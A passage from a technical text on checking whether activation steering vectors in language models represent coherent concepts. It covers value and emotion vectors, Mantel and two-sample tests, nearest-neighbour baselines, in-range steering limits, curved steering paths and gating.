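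Random vectors of the same length barely changed the emotion scores. The score for neutral speech was 0.60 without steering, 0.53–0.60 with four random vectors and 0.01–0.13 with the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors therefore do more than disturb the model, but this control does not show whether "angry" is the right label for one of them. To check the labels, Kuli compared the steered speech with the average of real recordings of each emotion, using the classifier's internal representation. Unrelated recordings had a cosine of 0.71 in this representation, so Kuli centred the vectors first. Speech steered towards anger then had a cosine of −0.02 with real angry speech and 0.28 with real happy speech. For surprise, the corresponding cosines were 0.14 and 0.38. This comparison and the scores in the table depend on the same classifier, and Kuli did not test the steered speech with human listeners.

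The weak anger is partly due to Moshi's output. When Kuli fed real angry recordings through the model, the re-rendered audio kept only 40% of their anger score. The figure for surprise was 77%, so the failure on surprise is mostly due to the vector.

The hidden states contain distinctions between emotions that the steering vectors miss. A linear classifier distinguished angry, happy and surprised clips from speakers it had not seen with 68% accuracy at layer 24, compared with 33% for guessing. A difference-of-means vector for anger includes everything that separates angry speech from neutral speech, and most of that also separates happy speech from neutral speech. A classifier can rely on the small part that differs between emotions.

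At layer 24, the leading principal component of the four vectors had cosines of 0.89–0.94 with angry, happy and surprise, but only about 0.25 in absolute value with sad. Kuli also tried removing this shared component by subtracting each vector's projection onto it, which changed the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to −0.56. A cosine near −0.5 is expected, because removing what three similar vectors share is nearly the same as subtracting their mean.

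Removing half of the shared component improved steering towards anger, raising the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowering the happy score from 0.33 to 0.16. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.02. Steering towards surprise got worse in both cases. The sad vector, which contained little of the component, steered about equally well throughout. Kuli concludes that the shared component is necessary for steering towards anger.

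Another possible explanation is that the remainders after full removal may be largely noise, which Kuli then scaled back up to full length before steering. They make up only 12–21% of the squared length for the three high-arousal emotions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a self-match of 0.65 between groups of five speakers implies 0.79 for ten, so about 21% of the angry vector's squared length is probably noise from the choice of speakers. A self-match for the remainders would show how much of them is repeatable.

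### Comparing a similarity matrix with a theory

With many concepts, researchers can test the whole pattern of cosines at once. The similarity matrix of $n$ vectors lists the cosine of every pair. It is symmetric, with ones on the diagonal, so it contains $n(n-1)/2$ separate values. If a theory predicts which concepts should be similar, researchers can put those predictions in a second matrix of the same size and correlate corresponding entries to measure how well the two match. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the entries, so the theory doesn't need to predict exact cosines.

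Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. It arranges values such as achievement, tradition and caring around a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. With 20 values, neighbours are 18° apart, so the predicted cosine for two values $k$ steps apart is

$$T_k = \cos(18^\circ \times k).$$

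This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral about it. They built vectors with seven methods. Four of these start from the hidden states of the two kinds of answer:

- CAA averages the activation differences.
- SAS does much the same after a sparse autoencoder has rewritten each hidden state as a combination of many features.
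- SphericalSteer rotates hidden states towards the CAA direction.
- ODESteer moves them in small steps towards the region that a classifier associates with the value.

The other three optimise the model's output. OPT uses gradient descent to make the matching answer more likely, BiPO trains one vector whose positive and negative versions make opposite answers more likely, and COLD-Steer estimates how a single training step would shift the hidden states. Abootorabi and colleagues treated all seven methods alike by using the average shift each caused in the hidden states as its vector.

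They centred the 20 vectors before computing cosines. This pushes the average cosine between different vectors towards −1/19, which is also the average in the predicted matrix, because the cosines around a full circle add up to zero. Centring also removes what the vectors have in common, which probably included some difference between human and machine writing, because most of the matching answers came from people and the neutral ones from a language model.

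The table gives the rank correlation with the theory, and the gain in percentage points in how often the model chose the matching answer.

| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B base | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
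| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Raw hidden states | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

The methods that start from hidden states reproduced some of the circle, while the optimised vectors reproduced almost none. Abootorabi and colleagues stress that both groups steered the target value comparably well, and suggest that optimised vectors reach the right answer through shortcuts. Their Qwen results support the claim of comparable steering, since OPT gained about as much as SphericalSteer. In Llama, the three optimised methods gained 6 to 8 points and three of the others gained 18 to 20, so the methods that steered less also tended to reproduce less of the circle. ODESteer is the exception, with a small gain but a correlation of 0.31.

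An optimised vector could also fail this test because it isn't repeatable. If training on new examples produced an unrelated direction for the same value, the cosines between values would be very unlikely to follow a circle. Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt all the vectors from new examples, but they reported only each set's correlation with the theory. The cosine between the old and new vectors for each value would show whether the vectors are repeatable.

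The baseline in the last row uses the average hidden state for the matching answers, without subtracting the neutral ones. It already correlates with the theory at 0.22 in the base model. In this baseline, the average cosine was only 0.0009 higher for values in the same family than for opposing groups, compared with 0.39 higher for CAA. Such a small difference would be surprising for centred hidden states, so the baseline may be uncentred, in which case some of CAA's advantage could come from centring.

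Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) lowered the correlation for every method. Larger models had higher correlations. For CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter version. Small differences between models are less reliable, because Abootorabi and colleagues give two figures for CAA in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 when they compare models and 0.50 when they compare methods, without explaining the discrepancy.

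They also tested whether the circle matched the vectors' effects on behaviour. They added each value's vector, measured the change in accuracy on the questions for the other 19 values, and subtracted each vector's average effect and each target value's average change. They then grouped the pairs of values by distance on the circle and computed a rank correlation between closeness and the mean remaining change. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.33–0.83 for the methods based on hidden states and 0.08–0.20 for the optimised ones. In Llama, it was 0.43–0.99 for the methods based on hidden states and negative for the optimised ones.

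This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on cosines. Across the seven methods and two models, a vector set's match with the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a related measure of transfer that also accounts for its size. The gain on the target value had a correlation of 0.78 with the same measure, so with only 14 data points, geometry was not clearly the better predictor.

### The Mantel test

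Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below $10^{-13}$ for the correlation of 0.51. According to their appendix, they used a standard test, which gives this result for 190 independent observations. But the 190 cosines come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs, so one badly estimated vector affects 19 cosines. The cosines also constrain one another. If $u$ is very similar to $v$, and $v$ to $w$, then $u$ and $w$ cannot be at right angles.

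The usual solution is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967 and which *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) sets out step by step. For steering vectors, it works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation between the measured matrix and the predicted one.
2. Randomly reassign the names of the concepts in one matrix, moving each concept's row and column together.
3. Recompute the correlation.
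4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Add one to the number of shuffles whose correlation is at least as high as the original, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

Moving whole rows and columns preserves the dependence between the cosines. Shuffling the 190 entries individually would destroy it and repeat the original mistake. With 9,999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001.

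Abootorabi and colleagues report no Mantel test or other permutation test in the main text or appendices. For a circular theory, however, one can bound the standard deviation of the correlation over all possible shuffles without their data. Every value on the circle has the same 19 predicted cosines, so the correlation doesn't change if some vectors are more similar to all the others. Of the 190 degrees of freedom in the matrix, the overall mean uses one and these differences between vectors use 19, which leaves 170. The standard deviation is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{170}$, or 0.077, which is hardly more than the 0.073 for independent pairs.

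The shape of the distribution is unknown, since correlations over shuffles need not follow a bell curve. Cantelli's inequality holds for any shape and bounds the chance of a correlation of at least $\rho$:

$$p \le \frac{1/170}{1/170 + \rho^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.51$, this gives an upper bound of 0.02 on the p-value. The true p-value is probably far smaller, so the main result would remain significant under a Mantel test, though a p-value such as $10^{-13}$ relies on an assumption that the data don't meet. For the raw hidden states, with $\rho = 0.22$, the upper bound is 0.11, so only running the test could show whether the correlation is significant.

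The second theory in the study allows a much weaker test. Abootorabi and colleagues built vectors for six moral foundations, which the theory divides into a family of two (care and equality) and a family of four. In Qwen, the average CAA cosine was 0.10 higher within families than between them, which they present as evidence that their result is not limited to Schwartz's values. But there are only 15 ways to choose two foundations out of six, so the lowest p-value a permutation test could give is 1/15, or about 0.07, even if the theory's division produced the largest difference.

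A non-significant Mantel test is weak evidence against structure. *Adaptive Mantel Test for Association Testing in Imaging Genetics Data* (2017) notes that the classical version has very low power even in moderately high-dimensional data. For tests that resample the data instead, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) reports inflated false-positive rates at small sample sizes, about 7% for one such test.

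### Shared text and vocabulary

A significant Mantel test shows that the similarities follow the theory more closely than expected by chance, but the cause could still be the texts used to build the vectors. The arguments used to build the Schwartz vectors often have several value labels, and compatible values are likely to appear together. Vectors for neighbouring values may therefore come partly from the same or similar arguments, which raises their cosine similarity just as overlapping samples do.

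Abootorabi and colleagues ran three checks on the data. With a new set of 200 examples per value, the CAA correlations were 0.44 in Qwen and 0.53 in Llama. After a language model paraphrased every question and answer, they were 0.46 and 0.49. Correlations for the optimised methods stayed between −0.09 and 0.10 in all three checks. These results make it unlikely that the CAA correlations are due to chance in sampling or wording. The data could still be responsible, because paraphrases keep the topic and new examples have the same tendency to combine values.

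The third check used a set that favoured arguments with a single label, though only about half the examples had just one. The CAA correlation fell to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.43 in Llama. The baseline for raw hidden states also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 in Qwen, which Abootorabi and colleagues take as a sign that the sample's composition had changed. But shared arguments would raise the baseline too, so we would expect it to fall under either explanation. A set with only single-label arguments would be more informative, even if it covered fewer values.

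Research on emotion vectors provides a better baseline for the effect of vocabulary. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used Gemma 2 27B to repeat a study that Sofroniew and colleagues had done on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions without naming it. Hollowell averaged Gemma's hidden states over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The main axis of variation among these vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal. The correlations for Claude were 0.81 and 0.66.

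Hollowell then looked for the same pattern in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The emotions already formed similar families, and the correlation with valence was 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. Much of the valence pattern therefore comes from individual words, while the layers contribute most of the arousal pattern.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes a related argument about whether such directions encode emotion concepts. Averages of static word vectors, which ignore context, were enough to decode the emotion of a text, even on new topics. This worked even when the texts couldn't name the emotion, because a story about despair still contains words that usually occur near "desperate". The same baseline would be easy to compute for the Schwartz values. If averaged word vectors from the matching and neutral answers also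 gave a correlation of 0.5 with the circle, the steering vectors would be no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

The results also depend on which model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compares two open models, Gemma and Apertus, using stories written by each. It reports that correlations with arousal were more than twice as high with Gemma's stories, whichever model supplied the hidden states. A weak arousal axis may therefore be due to the stories.

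*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used regression to find two directions that recover valence and arousal scores, and the emotion vectors formed a circle when projected onto them. Some resemblance to the expected circle is unsurprising, because the directions were chosen to match the scores. The comparison with Schwartz's theory is stricter, because it uses the full cosines and involves no fitting.

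### Prompt templates and personality traits

Steering vectors for unrelated concepts can be similar when they are generated partly from the user's prompt. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce a steering vector from a written description of a concept, such as "references to legal terminology". One version of the network receives only the description. Another also receives the user's prompt and the hidden states that the steered model computes for it. Across 2,500 vectors for ten concepts, the version that receives the prompt produced vectors with high cosine similarity within each concept, but also noticeable similarity between concepts. The similarity between concepts was much weaker in the version that receives only the description.

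Sun and colleagues hypothesize that the similarity comes from prompt templates and linguistic structure shared across concepts, but they did not test this directly. The hypothesis is plausible because the similarity was stronger in the version that receives the prompts. One could test it by splitting the cosines between concepts according to whether the two vectors came from the same user prompt, as described earlier for answer letters. The prompt-dependent part of the similarity is not necessarily a defect, because the version that receives the prompts also steered better. On concepts absent from training, it scored 0.61 out of 2 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.37 for the other version.

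Papers on personality vectors often interpret the cosine similarities between vectors directly. *PERSONA* (2026) reports similarities of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". It attributes these values to cultural stereotypes that the model learned from its training data. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for six personality factors in four small models and found that it aligned most strongly with extraversion. Its authors call the results preliminary and plan to use more varied data to reduce entanglement between the vectors.

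The stereotype could also come from the examples, as length did for the politeness vector, if whoever wrote the calm answers made them sound reliable too. A second set of examples that includes both reliable and unreliable calm characters would separate the two explanations. If the new calm vector still had a cosine near 0.75 with "dependable", the association would more likely come from the model.

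## Where steered hidden states lie among natural ones

The checks so far compare vectors or the differences between pairs of hidden states. A researcher can also check where steered hidden states lie relative to natural ones. Natural hidden states are those the model produces without intervention, while steered ones are recorded after the vector has been added at the same layer or an earlier one. If a refusal vector moves ordinary states to where the model's states lie when it refuses without steering, the vector probably reproduces a change that also occurs without steering. If the steered states don't resemble any natural ones, the refusals may be a side effect of disturbing the hidden states.

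### Counting the neighbours that show the behaviour

1. Divide the prompts into three sets. Build the vector from one set, collect natural states from another and keep the third for steering.
2. Run the model on the second set without steering. Record the hidden state at a fixed layer and token position, and label it by whether the model showed the behaviour. Keep equal numbers of both kinds.
3. From the third set, take the prompts on which the model does not show the behaviour by itself. Run each with and without the vector, recording the state at the same layer and position.
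4. For each steered state, find the $k$ nearest natural states and compute the share that show the behaviour.
5. Do the same for the unsteered states, and for states steered with a norm-matched random vector, which has a random direction and the same length as the steering vector.
6. Average over prompts, and compute error bars from the variation between prompts, because the $k$ neighbours of one state are not independent.

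Suppose the share of nearest neighbours that show the behaviour is 0.20 for unsteered states and 0.85 for steered ones. The 0.85 should be compared with the starting value of 0.20, rather than with the 0.50 expected from drawing states at random from the balanced pool. A few natural states may also be hubs, which appear among the neighbours of unusually many others, so it helps to check whether the same few states account for most of the count.

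The random vector is a weaker control than it seems. If $r$ is the random vector and $p$ a natural state, the squared distance after adding $r$ is

$$\lVert h + r - p\rVert^2 = \lVert h - p\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 + 2\,r\cdot(h-p).$$

The middle term is the same for every $p$, and the last is small because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every $h - p$. All the distances grow by about the same amount, so the neighbours barely change and the share stays near 0.20 almost automatically. Two more demanding controls are a steering vector for an unrelated behaviour, scaled to the same length, and the difference between two natural states with the same label, because both point in directions along which hidden states vary.

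The result also depends on the layer where the states are compared. At the layer where the researcher adds the vector, the model has not yet processed it. Adding a CAA vector there will usually, by construction, bring a state closer to the group with the behaviour, provided the two groups are well separated. The test is more informative several layers later, when the outcome depends on what the model did with the vector, although part of any match still arises because the residual stream carries the vector forward.

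### Linzen's baselines

Research on word analogies had a related problem. The standard test is to find, for example, the word that relates to "scream" as "debugging" relates to "debug". Researchers add the offset $a^* - a$ ("debugging" minus "debug") to the vector $b$ for "scream" and pick the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. A correct answer seemed to show that the offset encoded the grammatical relation.

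In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested word2vec vectors on 14 categories of analogy and found that the nearest word often reflected the starting point. When every word could be the answer, the nearest one was the starting word $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in 5%. Researchers had avoided this result by excluding the three input words from the possible answers. With that exclusion, the method was right 60% of the time on average. Simpler searches that ignored some or all of the offset also had some success, and each of them has a counterpart in steering.

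| Linzen's search | Point whose neighbours count | Counterpart in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Offset method | $b + (a^* - a)$ | the steered state, $h + \lambda v$ |
| Only $b$ | $b$ | the unsteered state, $h$ |
| Ignore $a$ | $b + a^*$ | the midpoint between $h$ and the average state with the behaviour |
| Opposite offset | $b - (a^* - a)$ | $h - \lambda v$ |
| Reversed problem | $b^* - (a^* - a)$ | a state with the behaviour, minus $\lambda v$, counting neighbours without it |

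Linzen's margins imply an average accuracy of about 31% for the search that ignored $a$ and 24% for the one that used only $b$. For plurals, the search that used only $b$ was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction gave the right answer 45% of the time. A plural was often the closest word to its singular, so the offset hardly mattered. In a steering experiment, it would be an equivalent warning sign if subtracting the vector raised the share of neighbours with the behaviour about as much as adding it did.

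Reversing the analogies lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average, even though only the sign of the offset changed. For American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Across categories, these changes correlated at 0.72 with the changes in accuracy for the search that used only the starting word. The crowding of the neighbourhood therefore affects the result in both cases.

For these reasons, the margin over the baselines is more informative than the raw score. Of the three sets of word vectors that Linzen compared, the one with the lowest overall accuracy, 0.53, had the largest margin, 0.42, over using only $b$, so it gave the best evidence for consistent offsets. Similarly, a steering vector that raises the share from 0.20 to 0.70 is better supported than one that raises it from 0.75 to 0.90.

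### Why the starting point wins

Fournier and colleagues explain the pull of the starting word by splitting the score of the correct answer into three terms. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ for the offset from the example pair and $o_b = b^* - b$ for the true offset. Leaving aside lengths, the similarity between $b + o_a$ and the correct word $b^*$ is

$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b.$$

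The term $b\cdot b^*$ measures how similar the two words of the pair are. The term $o_a\cdot o_b$ measures whether the offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to detect. The remaining term, $o_a\cdot b$, does not involve the correct answer. When Fournier and colleagues averaged the terms over each of 40 relations, the similarity within pairs was the largest, and the agreement between offsets was positive but almost always smaller.

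The same algebra shows when the correct word beats the starting word. If all word vectors have length 1, $b^*$ is closer to $b + o_a$ than $b$ is when

$$o_a\cdot o_b > 1 - b\cdot b^*.$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_b$. If the two offsets are equally long, the inequality holds only when their cosine exceeds 0.5. In the word2vec data described earlier, the average cosine for each type of relation was at most 0.30, so it is unsurprising that the starting word was usually nearest. The offsets are about as long as the word vectors, which leads Fournier and colleagues to rule out the simpler explanation that the offsets are too short to leave the neighbourhood of $b$.

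The calculation for steering is similar. Let $h$ be the unsteered state for a prompt, and $h + \delta$ the natural state for the same prompt with the behaviour, such as the one at the matching answer letter. The steered state $h + \lambda v$ is closer to $h + \delta$ than to its own starting point when

$$\lambda > \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\,v\cdot\delta}.$$

If the activation differences have equal length and an average cosine $m$ with the steering vector, a typical steered state is closer to its natural counterpart than to its starting point only when the multiplier exceeds $1/(2m^2)$. In the experiments by Braun and colleagues on Llama 2, $m$ was about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable, so the required multipliers are about 2 and more than 8. The experiments used a multiplier of 1, so even on the most steerable datasets, a typical steered state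 would have stayed closer to its starting point.

A researcher should therefore remove each prompt's own natural states from the pool of neighbours, as analogy researchers remove the input words. A high share then shows that the steered state reached the region of the behaviour, but not necessarily the point where the model would have been for that prompt. This distinction also motivates the pair-shuffling test.

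### The effects of a constant shift

Some patterns among steered states arise from the addition alone. If every state receives the same $\lambda v$, the vector cancels in the difference between any two of them:

$$(h_i + \lambda v) - (h_j + \lambda v) = h_i - h_j.$$

The Euclidean distances among the steered states are therefore the same as before steering, and so are their nearest neighbours among themselves. If a plot shows the steered states in a compact cluster, well away from the unsteered ones, this shows only that they were already compact and that the vector is long. The distances are unchanged at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. If they shrink or grow at later layers, the model's own processing has changed them.

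Cosines, in contrast, rise mechanically. Suppose the states and $v$ all have length 1, every state is at right angles to $v$, and two states have a cosine of $c$ before steering. Afterwards their dot product is $c + \lambda^2$ and each has a squared length of $1 + \lambda^2$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{c + \lambda^2}{1 + \lambda^2}.$$

| Strength $\lambda$ | Unrelated states ($c = 0$) | Related states ($c = 0.3$) |
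|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Steering at strength 2 makes two unrelated hidden states look highly similar, and adding a random vector of the same length would too. The added vector acts like the common mean that causes anisotropy. Centring the steered states, by subtracting their average from each one, removes the added vector, so a claim that steering makes hidden states more alike should be based on centred states.

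### Two-sample tests

Even with the right baselines, the share of neighbours with the behaviour doesn't measure how far away they are. Suppose the unsteered states lie around $(0, 0)$, while the states with the behaviour form two tight clusters around $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$. Their average is $(4, 0)$, so the steering vector is $(4, 0)$ and the steered states land around that point. They are 3 units from each cluster and 4 units from where they began, so all their nearest neighbours show the behaviour, but no natural state is close to them. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same problem in *Kernelized Activation Steering*. They point out that no steering strength fixes it, because the line from the unsteered states passes between the clusters.

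The nearest-neighbour two-sample test detects such cases. Mark Schilling published it in 1986, and Norbert Henze extended the theory in 1988. The researcher pools the steered states with natural states that show the behaviour, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every state in the pool, and computes the share $T$ that come from the same group as the state itself. If both groups have $n$ independent states from the same distribution, the expected share is

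$$\frac{n-1}{2n-1},$$

or 0.497 for groups of 100. In the example with two clusters, the steered states are one another's neighbours and so are the natural ones, which makes $T$ about 1.

A $T$ near 0.5 indicates little difference between the steered and natural target states, which supports the coherent-feature claim. However, a test on a small sample can easily miss a difference, and a test on a large sample will almost always detect one, because a constant shift preserves the spread and shape of the unsteered group, which rarely match those of the natural target group exactly. The size of $T$ is therefore more informative than its p-value. Computing $T$ for unsteered states pooled with the same target states gives a useful reference value.

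As in the Mantel test, the p-value comes from many random shuffles, here of the group labels. Each shuffle must give all of a prompt's states the same label. Suppose the steered group contains 20 prompts and the natural group 20 others, with hidden states from ten tokens per prompt. States from the same prompt tend to be close, so the five nearest neighbours of every state may all come from its own prompt. $T$ is then 1 even if steering did nothing. Shuffling the 400 labels individually gives values of $T$ around 0.5, so the observed 1 looks highly significant. Moving whole prompts between the groups gives 1 in every shuffle, so the p-value is correctly 1.

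If both groups use the same prompts, the bias goes the other way. A state's nearest neighbour may be its counterpart in the other group, which lowers $T$ and can hide a real difference. Each shuffle should then randomly swap or keep the two labels within each prompt, applying the same choice to all of that prompt's tokens.

Maximum mean discrepancy, another two-sample measure, compares the average similarity within and between groups, using a similarity function called a kernel. With a linear kernel, it compares only the groups' averages. A steering vector with a multiplier of 1 moves the average of the source states exactly onto that of the target states used to build it, so the linear version is zero even if the two distributions have entirely different shapes. With a Gaussian kernel, under which only nearby points have high similarity, the measure is zero only if the distributions are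 identical.

Abdullaev and colleagues turn this measure into a steering method that moves each state towards nearby target examples and away from nearby source examples. They report that Gemma and Qwen complied with harmful requests more often with this method than with a fixed vector, while Llama complied equally often with both. This suggests that a single direction leaves something out in Gemma and Qwen, but the evidence is indirect because they compared the models' answers rather than where the steered states landed.

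### Limiting steering to the natural range

How far a steered state can move before it becomes unnatural depends on how much natural states vary in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For natural states with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a state $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

If the states have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 5 from the mean is 0.5 standard deviations along the first axis and 5 along the second.

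Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use this distance to set the steering strength for each token. They project the hidden states onto the principal components that hold 40% of the variance, measure how far each natural target state lies from the target mean, and take the 95th percentile of these distances as the limit. They then add the largest multiple of the difference-in-means vector that keeps the steered state within the limit. If no multiple does, they use the one that comes closest. They steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups well.

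The tests used free-form answers from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on datasets covering hallucination, preference for immediate rewards, and refusal. Here "aligned" means only that an answer shows the target behaviour. The score below, averaged over the six models, is the share of initially unaligned answers that steering corrected, and is negative when steering made the results worse. MERA is a competing method that raises each state's dot product with the vector to a set target.

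| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| CAA, multiplier 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, multiplier 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA failed most clearly on the refusal data in Gemma-2-2B. Its average multiplier was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering. Its text had a perplexity of 18.1, compared with 7.9, and its score was 0.01, compared with 0.92. Vogels and colleagues argue that MERA drove the states out of range, but their evidence in the main text is limited to multipliers, perplexities and examples. Counting the states beyond the limit would test the explanation directly. A large multiplier was not always harmful, since In-Distribution Steering used an average multiplier of 0.33 on the reward data and the perplexity was only 4.0.

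These results are fairly favourable to a single-vector account. The direction was the same for every token and only the distance along it varied, so the failed assumption was that one strength suits all states. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit, because the methods also differed in how they chose layers.

Being "in range" also doesn't guarantee that a steered state resembles natural ones. The limit doesn't cover the 60% of the variance outside the chosen components, where a steered state could be quite unusual. Choosing the largest permitted multiple also puts the state on the boundary, farther from the target mean than about 95% of the natural target states. A two-sample test might well distinguish such states from natural ones.

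### Straight and curved paths

A straight path between two groups of natural states can leave the natural range even if both ends lie within it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a known order, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the hidden states at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Days of the week and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves.

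They then moved the hidden state from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers. To measure how unnatural these probabilities were, they fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities and added up the steered probabilities' distances from it along the path.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
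|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight path was on average about 2.8 times as unnatural as the curved path. On the curved path, probability shifted through the intermediate answers in order. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

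The two paths have the same endpoints, so the whole difference comes from the states in between. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint between two days that are three apart would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every natural state. Adding the full difference between the two averages would still reach the target. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a fraction of a steering vector to produce a moderate version of such a concept, but not against using the vector at full strength.

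The CAA vector for "three days later" would be zero, because each day is the start of one difference and the end of another, so the seven differences add up to zero. If the differences are equally long, their average pairwise cosine is −1/6. Checking directional agreement would correctly rule out this vector, but that would not show that the model lacks a coherent representation of weekdays.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would make the output probabilities follow their natural curve. They then compared the resulting path with the natural curve of hidden states. The natural curve explained 77% of the variation for weekdays and 47% for ages, compared with 42% and 24% for a straight line. Restricting the search to 32 principal components of the natural states probably improved the match, but the match is still evidence that the model uses the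 curved arrangement.

Curvature can also affect neighbour tests. Over short distances a smooth curve is nearly straight, so close neighbours usually have similar meanings, but if the curve folds back on itself, states with different meanings can also be close together. This happened for some widely separated positions in a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on a car moving through a valley. Straight-line distances between the model's hidden states had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances between its beliefs about position.

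In all these tasks, the answer directly names the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues note that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain untested, and that the relevant geometry may be harder to find for these behaviours. Results for weekdays are therefore weak evidence that a refusal vector needs a curved path.

### Checking the starting state

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use nearest neighbours to decide whether to steer at all. Their gate looks at the unsteered state at the last token of the prompt, scaled to length 1, and measures the angle $\rho$ to its 32nd nearest neighbour among the examples of undesired behaviour used to build the steering method. It compares $\rho$ with a reference value, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, the 98th percentile of the same measure within those examples, and multiplies the steering shift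 by

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + (\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{200}}.$$

The gate steers familiar prompts almost fully and leaves unfamiliar ones almost untouched. The test used Llama 3.1 8B with steering built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The other columns show accuracy on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and MMLU exam questions.

| Method | True and informative answers, TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
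|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| CAA | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| CAA with gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| SphericalSteer with gate | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |

Without the gate, a vector that made answers more truthful also destroyed most of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. This is evidence against a specific truthfulness direction with the same meaning everywhere in the space. The vector could represent truthfulness only near the states that produced it, or it could be large enough to disrupt calculation whatever its direction. Adding a random vector of the same norm to the hidden states on the mathematics prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

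The gate is sensitive to its settings. With an exponent of 200, a state 1% closer than the reference value receives 88% of the shift, and a state 1% farther away receives 12%. When Dalili and colleagues raised the reference from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile in tests of their own steering method, the TruthfulQA score rose from 65.5% to 69.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.5% to 11.6%.

One cause is that the reference states came from questions with their answers, whereas the gate tests prompts that have no answer yet. Even the median TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile of the reference distances, and the median GSM8K prompt was at the 99.2nd. The GSM8K prompts also contained five worked examples, so some of their distance may reflect format. A neighbour test on steered states would have the same problem if the natural states came from a different token position.

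The gate shows where steering is safe to apply, but it doesn't measure where the steered states end up. Its success is therefore not evidence that those states resemble natural states with the desired behaviour.

### Interpreting where the states land

When steered hidden states lie among natural examples of the behaviour, and are as close to their neighbours as natural states usually are, later layers receive much the same input as when the behaviour arises without steering. The simplest explanation is then that the vector triggered the process that normally produces the behaviour. This supports the claim that the model uses the feature in unsteered text.

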